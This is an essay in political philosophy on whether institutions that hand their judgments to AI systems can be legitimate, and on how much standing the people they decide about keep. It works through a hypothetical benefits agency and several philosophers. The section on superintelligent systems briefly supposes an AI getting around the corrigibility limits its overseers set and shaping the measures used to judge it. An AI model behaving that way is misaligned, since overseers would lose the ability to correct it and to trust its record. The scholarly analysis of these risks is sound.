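# Legitimacy and the standing of people in institutions where AI makes most judgments

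## What legitimacy and standing mean, and when a decision stops depending on human judgment

Legitimacy is an institution's right, as distinct from its power, to make binding decisions. Philosophers have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states, but the question arises for any court, agency, employer or university that can change a person's life without that person's agreement. It takes a new form when these institutions delegate judgments to AI systems. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) lists university admissions, pre-trial detention, employee screening, immigration and healthcare among the fields where automated systems now make or shape decisions about people. Officials sometimes still decide each case themselves, sometimes only sign the decision, and sometimes don't look at the case at all. The term AI-made judgment covers every decision whose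 content comes from an AI system, including one that a person signs.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

A gang that controls a street can give orders and collect money, and the shopkeepers may obey for years, but the gang has no right to rule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out a widely held view that an effective authority claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence for its orders to be followed, while a legitimate authority actually has that right.

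The difference matters most to people when a decision has just gone against them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that a legitimate institution gives people content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whatever they think of the particular rule. A club member who agreed to the rules has such a reason to follow one that seems silly. Similarly, when a legitimate benefits agency turns down a claim, the claimant has some reason to accept the refusal, or at least to fight it by appeal rather than fraud, even if they believe the agency was wrong.

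An institution can act lawfully without being legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that international bodies become legitimate simply because states created them by the proper legal procedures, since many of the consenting states are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights. By the same reasoning, a statute that allowed a ministry to automate every decision would make the automation legal but leave open whether the ministry had the right to do it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept, however, that a company which hires and fires under laws made by a legitimate government needs no new authorisation.

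Stone and Mittelstadt worry about new power. When judges began to use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk posed by defendants, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had argued that AI requires no new legitimation where the system using it is already coercive, or where AI does not make coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new party, or a new kind of power over the same people, creates a new relation that needs its own justification.

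Accuracy is harder to separate from legitimacy, because the case for AI judgment so often rests on accuracy. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. A careful, well-meaning person with an excellent investment record would manage the friend's money better, but would still have no right to take it over. Whether someone may hold power is a separate question from how well they use it and for what ends. An institution can even do the right thing without any right to rule. The apartheid regime in South Africa was illegitimate, but there was still an overriding reason to let it enforce the law against murder.

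The example of the friend is persuasive because it is obvious who should decide about the friend's savings. It is less persuasive for public money, where somebody has to decide for everyone. Joseph Raz, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that an authority is normally legitimate when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. On his account, accuracy and legitimacy are still different, but better judgment is a large part of what could give an institution the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt are therefore taking a contested position when they deny that accuracy has this role.

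Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people accept an institution's decisions as rightful. The German sociologist Max Weber built his account of authority on it, arguing that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey. Surveys and experiments can measure such beliefs, but not whether the institution has the right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization are not arguing about how many others believe in it. Belief may be an especially poor guide to the legitimacy of automated systems. Stone and Mittelstadt give several reasons: people seldom re-examine what they use every day, the systems seem objective, and many are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them. The public has also misjudged more familiar institutions, such as Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their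 misconduct came out.

Some theorists don't separate the right from the belief so sharply. David Beetham holds that a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. On this view, an approval poll still proves little, but people's beliefs about what *would* justify an institution matter a good deal.

### Two kinds of standing

Standing is a recognised position from which a person can be heard, demand reasons, contest a decision, or take part in making it and answer for it. This definition covers both questioning a decision made by others and sharing in the decision, and a person can have standing to do one without the other. Aristotle distinguished the two in *Politics* when he asked who counts as a citizen. He defined a citizen in the strict sense as someone who shares in the administration of justice and in offices. The right to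 sue and be sued was not enough, he argued, because a treaty could give that right to a foreigner.

The standing of a person being judged is the position of someone who sues or answers a charge. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists what government owes people before it imposes any penalty, stigma or serious loss. The list includes a hearing before an impartial tribunal, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the law means, reasons that respond to those arguments, and some right of appeal.

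Juan DeJesus, a New Yorker on public assistance, lost his payments because he refused treatment for a drug addiction that he said he did not have. After he and others sued, the city introduced a review that let recipients submit a written statement but not appear in person. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this was not enough. It required that, before payments stop, the recipient get notice with reasons and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and argue in person before the decision maker, who must then state the grounds for the decision. The decision maker must also be impartial, which excludes anyone who took part in the determination under review. An agency would find that last condition hard to meet if the same AI system both refused claims and decided appeals.

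Voters, jurors, legislators and officials have a participant's standing, as do the scientist who referees a paper and the manager who decides a promotion. They vote, deliberate or decide, and afterwards they answer for the result. An institution can lose this accountability while everything else seems to go well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes a public agency that sends an applicant a clear, consistent and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule took the form it did. Yao fears that caseworkers will lose, through lack of practice, the judgment they would need to explain or resist such a decision, even as the agency's letters keep improving.

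Either kind of standing can exist without the other. An agency might use machines to give every claimant a patient hearing, full reasons and a quick appeal, without any official or citizen taking part in the judging. Conversely, a panel of officials might decide every case without listening to anyone.

### Four arrangements and a test

Consider an invented benefits agency that pays a disability allowance. It receives 100,000 claims a year and employs ten reviewers, each of whom works 1,600 hours. It could use AI in four ways, which leave progressively less to people:

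1. AI advises and a person decides. The reviewer reads the file, sees a recommendation and makes up their own mind.
2. AI drafts and a person signs. The system writes the decision and the reviewer approves it.
3. AI decides and a person hears appeals. No reviewer sees a claim unless the claimant objects.
4. AI decides and hears appeals. People may still write the rules, set the budget and look at the totals, but no person judges a case.

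Job titles and flow charts are a poor guide to which of these an agency has. A better test is whether the output of each decision would differ if the person had judged differently. Suppose a colleague with opposite views about what counts as being unable to work replaced a reviewer. Some of the letters would change if reviewers decide, but none would if they only sign. The output might stay the same because the reviewer lacks the power to alter it, or because the reviewer has that power but forms no opinion to act on. An agency's rules show only whether the reviewer has the power.

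Even a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would pass this test. This is one reason philosophers have developed the stricter idea of meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to human reasons and that some person understand it and be able to answer for what it does.

Engineers and lawyers more often describe human oversight in terms of loops. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a taxonomy in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that people now use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety, with too little attention to what the oversight consists of. The phrase can describe either a reviewer who decides or one who merely signs,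 so it hides the difference that matters to a claimant.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a more exact definition. A human is on the loop when the process would produce a decision anyway but some possible intervention by that human would prevent or change it. This could be true of a monitor who has fallen asleep, and it is also true of one who studies a claim closely and chooses to let it through. The paper concludes that if the process does not require the monitor's confirmation, watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the output. By the counterfactual test, however, the decision did depend on the attentive monitor's judgment, because they would have stepped in had they judged differently. This holds only for the claims they examined, so an agency that counts every monitored claim as supervised also counts claims that went through while the monitor was asleep.

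### How the agency changes while its rules stay the same

Ten reviewers working 1,600 hours have 16,000 hours between them, or 960,000 minutes. Spread over 100,000 claims, that leaves 9.6 minutes a claim.

Suppose a careful reading of a file takes 40 minutes. When the agency first bought its AI system, it had 42 reviewers, just enough to read everything, and its rule required a reviewer to decide each claim after considering the system's recommendation. The recommendations were good, and reviewers agreed with most of them. The backlog shrank, and when people retired, the agency left their posts empty. With 21 reviewers, each claim got about 20 minutes, and with ten it gets 9.6. Nobody has amended the rule, and every letter still carries a reviewer's name, but a reviewer who wants to read one file properly must now use the time meant for three others. The agency has gone from using AI to advise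 reviewers to using it to draft decisions, and no one can say when it chose to do so.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, also encourages rubber-stamping. More staff would not fully solve the problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgment itself.

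The reviewers may still be exercising judgment despite the average of 9.6 minutes, because some claims are simple and a sensible manager would save time on those and spend it on the rest. Reviewers have time for 24,000 full readings a year if they spend none on other claims. The AI system is the obvious candidate to choose those 24,000, since it can flag the claims about which it is least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines designs of this kind and notes their weakness: uncertain predictions go to a person, but confident ones may be rubber-stamped, and decisions that people routinely approve without independent evaluation may in substance be solely automated. A claimant about whom the system is confidently wrong would then be among those least likely to reach a person.

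Openly letting the AI system make the first decision can produce more human judgment than asking people to sign every decision. If the system refuses 30,000 claims and a tenth of those claimants appeal, the same ten reviewers have more than five hours for each appeal, but only 3,000 of the 100,000 claims get a real hearing. Whether that is better depends heavily on who appeals, since the 27,000 people who don't appeal may include many who were too ill or too discouraged to object.

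### Impersonal rules before AI

People lived under impersonal judgment long before AI. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, described the modern office as one that follows general rules, works from written files, and gives the governed a regulated way to appeal to a higher office. Older forms of rule had worked through individual privileges and favours. If the law grants the allowance to anyone with an income below a fixed limit, the clerk's opinion of the claimant ought to make no difference, and a calculator could do the clerk's job. Much ordinary administration therefore fails the counterfactual test at the level of the clerk, yet few people think it illegitimate for that reason. The legislature made the judgment when it chose the limit, and the claimant can check the calculation.

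Other decisions require discretion. Suppose the law withholds the allowance from claimants who miss a medical examination "without good cause". The legislature has not listed the good causes, so somebody must decide whether a cancelled bus or a panic attack counts. Waldron observes that law contains standards as well as determinate rules, and that a standard such as what is reasonable calls for thought about how it applies to a person's situation. An AI system that settles the meaning of good cause across 100,000 files is making judgments that the legislature left to officials. The claimant has no calculation to check, and the engineers who trained the system may never have considered cancelled buses. Some of them will have made policy without noticing, for instance by choosing which past decisions the system should learn from.

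Whether an agency of this kind is legitimate is a question for argument, because no count of opinions or outcomes can establish a right. Surveys and experiments are evidence of whether people think it is legitimate, and case reports are evidence of what happens to claimants and officials once AI makes the judgments. The answers to these three questions can easily differ. Nine in ten claimants might approve of an agency in which AI decides cases and hears the appeals, but their approval would not settle whether it is legitimate. Likewise, a sound argument that every claimant deserves a human hearing would not give the reviewer more than 9.6 minutes.

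## Philosophical arguments on whether AI could have a right to rule

Suppose parliament hands the disability agency to an AI system that decides every claim and hears every appeal. It refuses 30,000 people a year and makes fewer mistakes than the human reviewers did. Philosophers developed most of their accounts of what makes power rightful for states with human rulers, and the accounts disagree about this case.

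### Whose right is in question

An agency might have the right to decide through a machine even if no machine could have a right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between the people who hold power and the people subject to it, with the automated system only a means of exercising that power. The ministry that uses a system and the firm that designed it, for example, may each need a right to the power it gives them.

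Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that some systems also exercise power themselves. The Algorithmic City is his name for the social relations that pass through software such as search engines, online platforms and chatbots. He defines a system as exercising power when its decisions materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its makers and users could neither foresee nor control. One of his examples is the chatbot Claude, which its developer, Anthropic, trained on written principles. The first version of these principles drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. They had no order of priority, so the model had to settle how to weigh them. Lazar does not infer that the model is morally responsible, and he thinks its makers hold power over its users as well.

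Lazar uses "authority" for what most philosophers call legitimacy. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, often reaches reasonable rulings through what he considers an impeccable procedure. In his view, it still has no authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

Lazar also argues that the right to govern covers more than the right to give orders. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody there needs to obey, but the residents can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose which acts to allow. A benefits agency has a little of this power when its online form has no box for explaining a missed examination. Lazar would ask the same question about such a city even if its designers had all died.

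### Consent and democratic authorisation

Consent can make power rightful when people know what they are agreeing to and could reasonably refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often meet neither condition. People cannot consent to a system they don't know about, and many could not follow a technical explanation of one they do know about. A defendant facing a risk assessment cannot choose another court. Where alternatives exist, poor and marginalised people have the fewest, so they would be the most likely to live under systems that lack valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt would therefore rely on consent only where little is at stake.

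This objection applies equally to the old agency, because a disabled person with no other income never had a real chance to refuse judgment by human reviewers either. If that agency was still legitimate, its legitimacy came from something other than individual consent.

Democratic authorisation is the most likely basis for an AI's right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt object to power being distributed unequally, and democracy answers that objection by giving citizens equal influence over common decisions. A legislature licenses insurers, sets their capital requirements and forbids discrimination without fixing anyone's premium. It could authorise automated systems in the same way, so citizens would not have to vote on a model's design. No real democracy achieves equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt accept that legitimacy comes in degrees. Lazar also holds that authority comes from the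 community subject to it. He adds that when a ruler takes proper care but still makes a mistake, people have a weaker complaint if they authorised that ruler democratically.

On this account, AI-made judgment could be legitimate if parliament can authorise a machine as it authorises an insurer. The comparison is imperfect because a legislator can look up a premium, whereas a system's working interpretation of "good cause" is spread across 100,000 decisions. A parliament that has never seen that interpretation has authorised the machine without authorising the policy it applies. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) accordingly requires an unbroken chain of authorisation, like the one that ran from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate, in which people could name and contest each link. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*,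 draw on early modern Protestant thought to argue that communities must also be able to refuse algorithmic rule.

Publishing the pattern of decisions and letting ministers change it would repair much of the chain but, as Lazar explains, this is unlikely to happen by itself. Law has to be public to work, because people can only follow rules they know, and once they know a rule they can criticise it or openly break it. He calls publicity and openness to resistance "accidental virtues" of law. Software can secure compliance without either, so a legislature would have to deliberately require both and pay for them.

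### Public reason

Public reason is the requirement that political power be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens can understand and accept. Its best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. A government that defended its constitution with the doctrines of one church would fail this requirement, because reasonable citizens of other faiths could reject those doctrines. A ruler whose reasons nobody could follow would seem to fail it too.

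In 2018 Reuben Binns proposed that public reason could constrain algorithmic decisions in general. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it applies so broadly. Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials, such as basic liberties and the rule of law, they argue, and it cannot settle the detailed choices involved in building a system, such as how many people who would not have reoffended a court may detain in order to hold one who would. Reasonable people disagree about that, and shared reasons cannot resolve the disagreement. They make an exception for systems that have become part of society's basic structure. On this reading, public reason applies to parliament's decision to create an automated agency and to the basic rights of claimants, but most of the detail needs some other justification.

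It also matters why a system's reasons are hard to follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where human minds could not follow it even with full access. The risk-scoring tool COMPAS was opaque because its maker claimed trade secrecy, although the model itself was simple. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. Rost argues that only incomprehensibility would make public reason permanently impossible.

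### Track records and results

Joseph Raz's account is more favourable to AI. On his service conception, an authority earns its right to rule by helping people follow reasons they already have, so people don't have to understand how it reaches its decisions as long as they can check its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government.

The agency could run such a check by having a reviewer decide 500 randomly chosen claims afresh. At 40 minutes each, this would take about 333 hours, or a fifth of a working year. If the system agreed with these careful decisions more often than the hurried reviewers had, it would have a fair case on Raz's account, at least for claims of the kind in the sample. But the check uses the careful reviewer's decisions as the standard, so a system that was better than the reviewer would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed.

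Rost sees two further difficulties with systems far more capable than people. Their decisions may change society so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them, and the systems may be able to anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge them. For example, an agency whose refusals discouraged sick people from applying might report the drop in applications as a fall in disability.

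Some philosophers drop Raz's link between legitimacy and the subject's own reasons and judge institutions only by whether they produce good outcomes. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, objects that a pure test of results might permit cruelty to witnesses if the cruelty made verdicts more accurate. He prefers a mixed view that considers both outcomes and how people are treated. Rost objects that a test of results needs someone other than the ruler to judge whether the results are good. If only the system can tell whether a measure captures what people care about, its overseers must rely on the system's own assessment.

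In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good, taking citizens' preferences into account only where it thinks they matter. If its makers had overcome bias, hacking and the other known faults, anyone who values democracy for its results would have to accept rule by the algocrat as a moral obligation.

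A defender of democracy can reply that equality matters more than results, because giving some people more power than others marks them as wiser or worthier. Lechterman thinks this defence also fails. The algocrat is not a person and doesn't live among the citizens or collect privileges from them, so nobody becomes anybody's social inferior by obeying it. The case for democracy may then rest only on people's interest in seeing their social world as their own making, and he is unsure how much that interest weighs.

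His point about results is hard to reject because it follows almost directly from the view that good results justify rule. His point about equality depends on no human controlling the algocrat. If a company could retrain it, or a minister could adjust its definition of the common good, citizens would have a human superior after all.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Lechterman's algocrat would have a right to rule only if superior judgment can confer one. Estlund (2003) discusses the human version of this claim in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, where epistocracy means rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians breaks the case for epistocracy into three tenets: political questions have true answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two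 but rejects the third. A dietitian may know best what her brother-in-law should eat, but she has no right to control his meals.

Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Caplan answered that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed, and explained in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he did not mean the question rhetorically, because it sometimes has a good answer. He argued that the expert lacks a principle connecting knowledge to authority that every reasonable citizen could accept. Some reasonable citizens will doubt that economists, or graduates, are the right people to trust, and for Estlund that is enough to rule out expertise as a justification for authority.

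The dietitian's brother-in-law and the friend with the bad investments can be left to decide for themselves, but disability claims cannot be left to each claimant. The case against rule by experts therefore depends on the requirement that all reasonable citizens could accept the ruler, and critics have challenged that requirement. Mulligan argues that it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement, because reasonable people object to all of them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen contends in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that it does not block every form of epistocracy. By contrast, Viehoff rejects the move from expertise to authority in *Authority and Expertise*, without relying on doubts about who the experts are.

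Jason Brennan replies to Estlund that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling others, even if expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports this reply with approval. By this argument, the agency would have a reason to take decisions away from reviewers who get too many of them wrong, but an AI system would still need a separate justification for its right to make those decisions.

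AI might weaken Estlund's worry on some questions. If a system found tax fraud more reliably than any inspector in repeated public tests, it would be hard to reasonably doubt its skill. No such test exists for whether a panic attack is a good cause for missing an examination, because people who disagree about the answer will also disagree about which system got it right. Even where a test does exist, Raz and Estlund differ over whether passing it would give the system a right to rule. More data on accuracy could not settle that dispute, which remains unresolved after two decades of argument.

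### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher carried the worry about experts over to machines. Algocracy, in his neutral use of the word, is rule by algorithms, in which computer systems structure and limit human participation in public decisions. He begins with a version of the argument for epistocracy that Estlund regards as a threat:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people ought to judge the legitimacy of public procedures by those outcomes.
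2. In any society, some people can identify the better outcomes more reliably than the rest.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority belongs to an elite of knowledge.

The elite need not be a fixed class of clever people. Danaher, following Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that a group might be better placed for only one kind of decision, or only for a while. An AI system could be favoured for the same reason, and his own argument is about what is lost when it is:

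5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
7. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Premise 5 requires citizens to know more than what a system is for. Danaher says it is not enough for them to know that a program looks for likely tax evaders. To respect them as moral equals, the state must let them examine and criticise the factors it relies on, though they need not understand every line of code. This is demanding, and he admits that people already depend on experts to explain many of the decisions that affect them. He regards that dependence as a compromise to improve on where possible.

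Danaher gives three reasons for premise 6. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program is built on many others. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side and workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. The workers know why the warehouse runs this way but could not run it themselves. Danaher wrote before language models could produce a fluent explanation of any decision on request. Such explanations weaken premise 6 only if they give the actual reasons for the decision.

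On Danaher's mixed view, other benefits can outweigh a loss of participation and understanding. He therefore hesitates to endorse resistance, which the writer Evgeny Morozov had urged and which would mean blocking or dismantling the systems. Data-gathering technology is already everywhere and often goes unnoticed, and giving up algorithms would mean losing benefits such as the help they give understaffed tax offices in finding evaders. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky had argued that algorithms could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and had suggested that some of the unease about them comes from a majority that human bias favours. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he takes the possible gain in fairness seriously.

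The alternative is accommodation: keeping the systems while preserving people's part in the decisions. Danaher examines four ways to do it.

- **Human review.** European data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Review achieves little if nobody can interpret the system. If only specialists can, citizens and courts must defer to them, and epistocracy returns.
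- **Enhancing human minds.** Drugs or implants might narrow the gap between ordinary citizens and experts. Modest improvements would not let anyone follow a process with billions of components.
- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could turn cameras and sensors on officials. That would give them more data but no better grasp of how an algorithm used it.
- **Partnership with machines.** Each person could have an AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. Danaher points to the mixed human and computer chess teams of the time, in which top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. People who rely on assistants may end up deferring to those instead. Merging human minds with the machines he finds too speculative to count on.

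He concludes that some mix of review and enhancement offers the best hope, though not a very strong one. Assistants have since become the most practical of these ideas, because a claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain a refusal letter. This helps the claimant contest a decision but gives them no greater part in making it.

### Does opacity matter if a machine has no duties?

Danaher argues that rule must be understandable to be legitimate. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only by leading to breaches of rulers' duties and the public's rights. For example, a minister who conceals the reasons for a refusal breaks a duty to give them. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human government apply to them with less force. He concludes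 that critics of algocracy need a new argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that opacity is an outright legitimacy defect because people without access to reasons, or to credible substitutes for them, cannot form the beliefs that confer rightful authority. This argument concerns perceived legitimacy, and it doesn't answer Volkov. It also implies that an opaque system would not have this defect if the public happened to believe its reassurances.

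A better answer starts from the duties of the people who build and use the machine. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to those they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. If so, a ministry keeps its obligations even when it gives the work to a machine that has none. Volkov's reply is then strongest in Lazar's imaginary city, where no designer is still alive to owe anything. Even there, it does little to support the machine's own claim to rule, because a right to govern normally comes with duties to the governed, and something that can owe nothing is an odd candidate for that right. Infants have rights without duties, but when an infant inherited a throne, a regent governed on the child's behalf.

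### When the ruler is far more able than the ruled

Rost considers an extreme difference in ability. In his test case, a constitution gives a superintelligent system a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties. Other institutions keep all other powers, people can override or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He assumes the system tries to do its job. He then applies six requirements to it, having first tried each on an existing institution. They include corrigibility (people can correct the system or shut it down), subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level able to handle them) and non-domination (people are free from anyone's uncontrolled power, even power that is never used).

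| Requirement | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligent system | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot assess its explanations or its record | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators, emergency powers | It could get around the limits people set | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
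| Non-domination | European Commission | People cannot effectively contest what it does | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its successes tempt people to give it more to do | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on a single system | Better institutional design |

Rost classes four of the six failures (legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience) as structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system. He also expects safeguards to fail together. A central bank that explains itself poorly may still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leadership. These checks work separately because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge the bank's performance themselves. If overseers lost that ability, every check that depends on it would weaken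 at once.

From this Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. Public reason requires citizens who can follow a justification, Raz's account requires them to judge an authority's record, and citizens can contest arbitrary treatment only if they can recognise it. Rost's claim is right about these theories but too broad as a claim about all theories of government. Estlund's question applies however wide the gap is, since knowing even a thousand times more does not by itself give an expert the authority to rule.

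These theories may also need less than comparability. Most voters cannot evaluate monetary policy, and they manage because someone who can is willing to tell them when it goes wrong. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. A claimant who would never have discovered an obscure regulation can see that it applies once someone points it out. Rost argues that a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. But such a system might reach a decision by means nobody understands and still defend it with reasons anyone can check. That would work better for regulations and arithmetic than for questions of good cause, where the defence also requires judgment and a very capable system might make a bad defence persuasive.

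Rost answers the charge that a democratic standard was bound to reject a superhuman ruler by pointing out that it gives mixed results for existing institutions. His definition of the extreme case is a bigger problem. He calls a gap in ability radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the safeguards working, so it is true by definition that safeguards that depend on evaluation fail beyond this point. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether a particular system has reached it. The agency would have to find out, for instance by planting errors in the system's decisions and counting how many its reviewers catch.

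## Philosophical arguments on whether AI rule frees people or subordinates them

A claimant whose payments depend on a human reviewer has a reason to be polite to the reviewer, but would have no need to flatter a computer program. Some philosophers conclude that people would be freer and more equal if programs made official decisions, while others think this would only hide the people in charge. The dispute centers on two ideas, non-domination (freedom from anyone's uncontrolled power) and relational equality (the absence of social superiors and inferiors).

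### Domination and inferiority

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of non-domination, traces the idea to ancient Rome. He and others in this tradition, called republicans, hold that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he can do as he pleases only as long as the master lets him.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit argues that people interfere with a choice when they remove an option, replace it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. They dominate the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions dominates them even while letting them speak freely. For Pettit, domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing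 in a given society. His examples of these liberties include access to material resources, so his theory covers a benefits agency. People have enough protection when they pass the "eyeball test", which means they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear those people's power to interfere or to defer to them because of it.

Niko Kolodny offered a rival account in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks the underlying complaint is about standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. A person can be inferior in this sense by being exposed to someone's power, but also by having less influence over third parties than others have, or by receiving less regard without good reason. Not every such inequality is objectionable. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, gives the example of flight attendants, whose authority over passengers ends with the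 flight.

Pettit also emphasises that people can be dominated without knowing it, whereas on his reading of Kolodny they are subordinated only if the inequality registers with them in some way. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, he would no longer subordinate Nora but would still dominate her.

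Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about who can subordinate people. Pettit holds that a state or a company can dominate people just as an individual can. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superiors. On his view, citizens may still be inferior to officials, because the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". If the problem is inferiority to other people, replacing officials with software might seem to remove it.

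### The case for automation

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that such rule would largely free people. They use the phrase for any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from red-light cameras to programs that decide on parole. Republican philosophers value the rule of law because it subjects officials to rules. But somebody has to decide which law fits a case and what it requires, and wherever the law is vague, the citizen depends on that person's will.

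Pettit accepts official discretion under four conditions: people can contest decisions and have abuses punished, they have good grounds by local standards to trust the official, citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official, and those laws rest on reasons all can accept. Sparks and Jayaram test these conditions on police searches. Suppose a law that meets all four allows officers to search anyone under "reasonable suspicion". Because the standard is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgment when somebody complains. Whether a man walking home late gets searched still depends on one officer's judgment of him. As with a kind master, the officer's good intentions don't remove his power over the man. Sparks and Jayaram cite Justice Douglas, who objected in *Terry v. Ohio* to letting police pick a person up "whenever they do not like the cut of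 his jib".

Pettit could reply that no state can do without discretion, and that citizens would dominate one another if nobody enforced the law. Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation now offers an alternative. A system without a will or intentions cannot dominate anyone on Pettit's definition. It also applies the same rule to everybody, so people can predict its decisions and plan around them. Their fate no longer depends on an official's mood or on whether they showed the official enough respect.

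Sparks and Jayaram make a parallel argument from equality. The rule of law prevents hierarchy only if officials interpret the rules in good faith. Software may interpret a rule badly, but it has no ends of its own to serve by doing so. Kolodny had also written favourably of inherited laws, because dead legislators cannot be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram point out that software could enforce such laws, which the dead cannot do, and that it would be no more a social superior than the dead are.

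The argument is harder to apply to the police search. A program might decide whether a given set of facts amounts to reasonable suspicion, but the officer would still choose whom to watch and which facts to enter. Cameras could remove that choice only by putting everyone under surveillance. Automation removes more discretion where officials decide from a file, as the disability agency does, though the file still depends on the judgment of the doctor who wrote the medical report.

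### Whose will the system carries out

A minister who thinks panic attacks are excuses could have the agency's system built to reject them. Though the system would have no will of its own, it would carry out the minister's. Sparks and Jayaram compare this with rulers who use legislation as a tool of their own power, and give two answers.

The republican theorist Frank Lovett argues that even self-serving rulers dominate people less once they bind themselves to public rules. Their subjects then know what to expect and don't have to curry favour. For example, a minister who must write a prejudice into a general rule cannot use it to single out one claimant.

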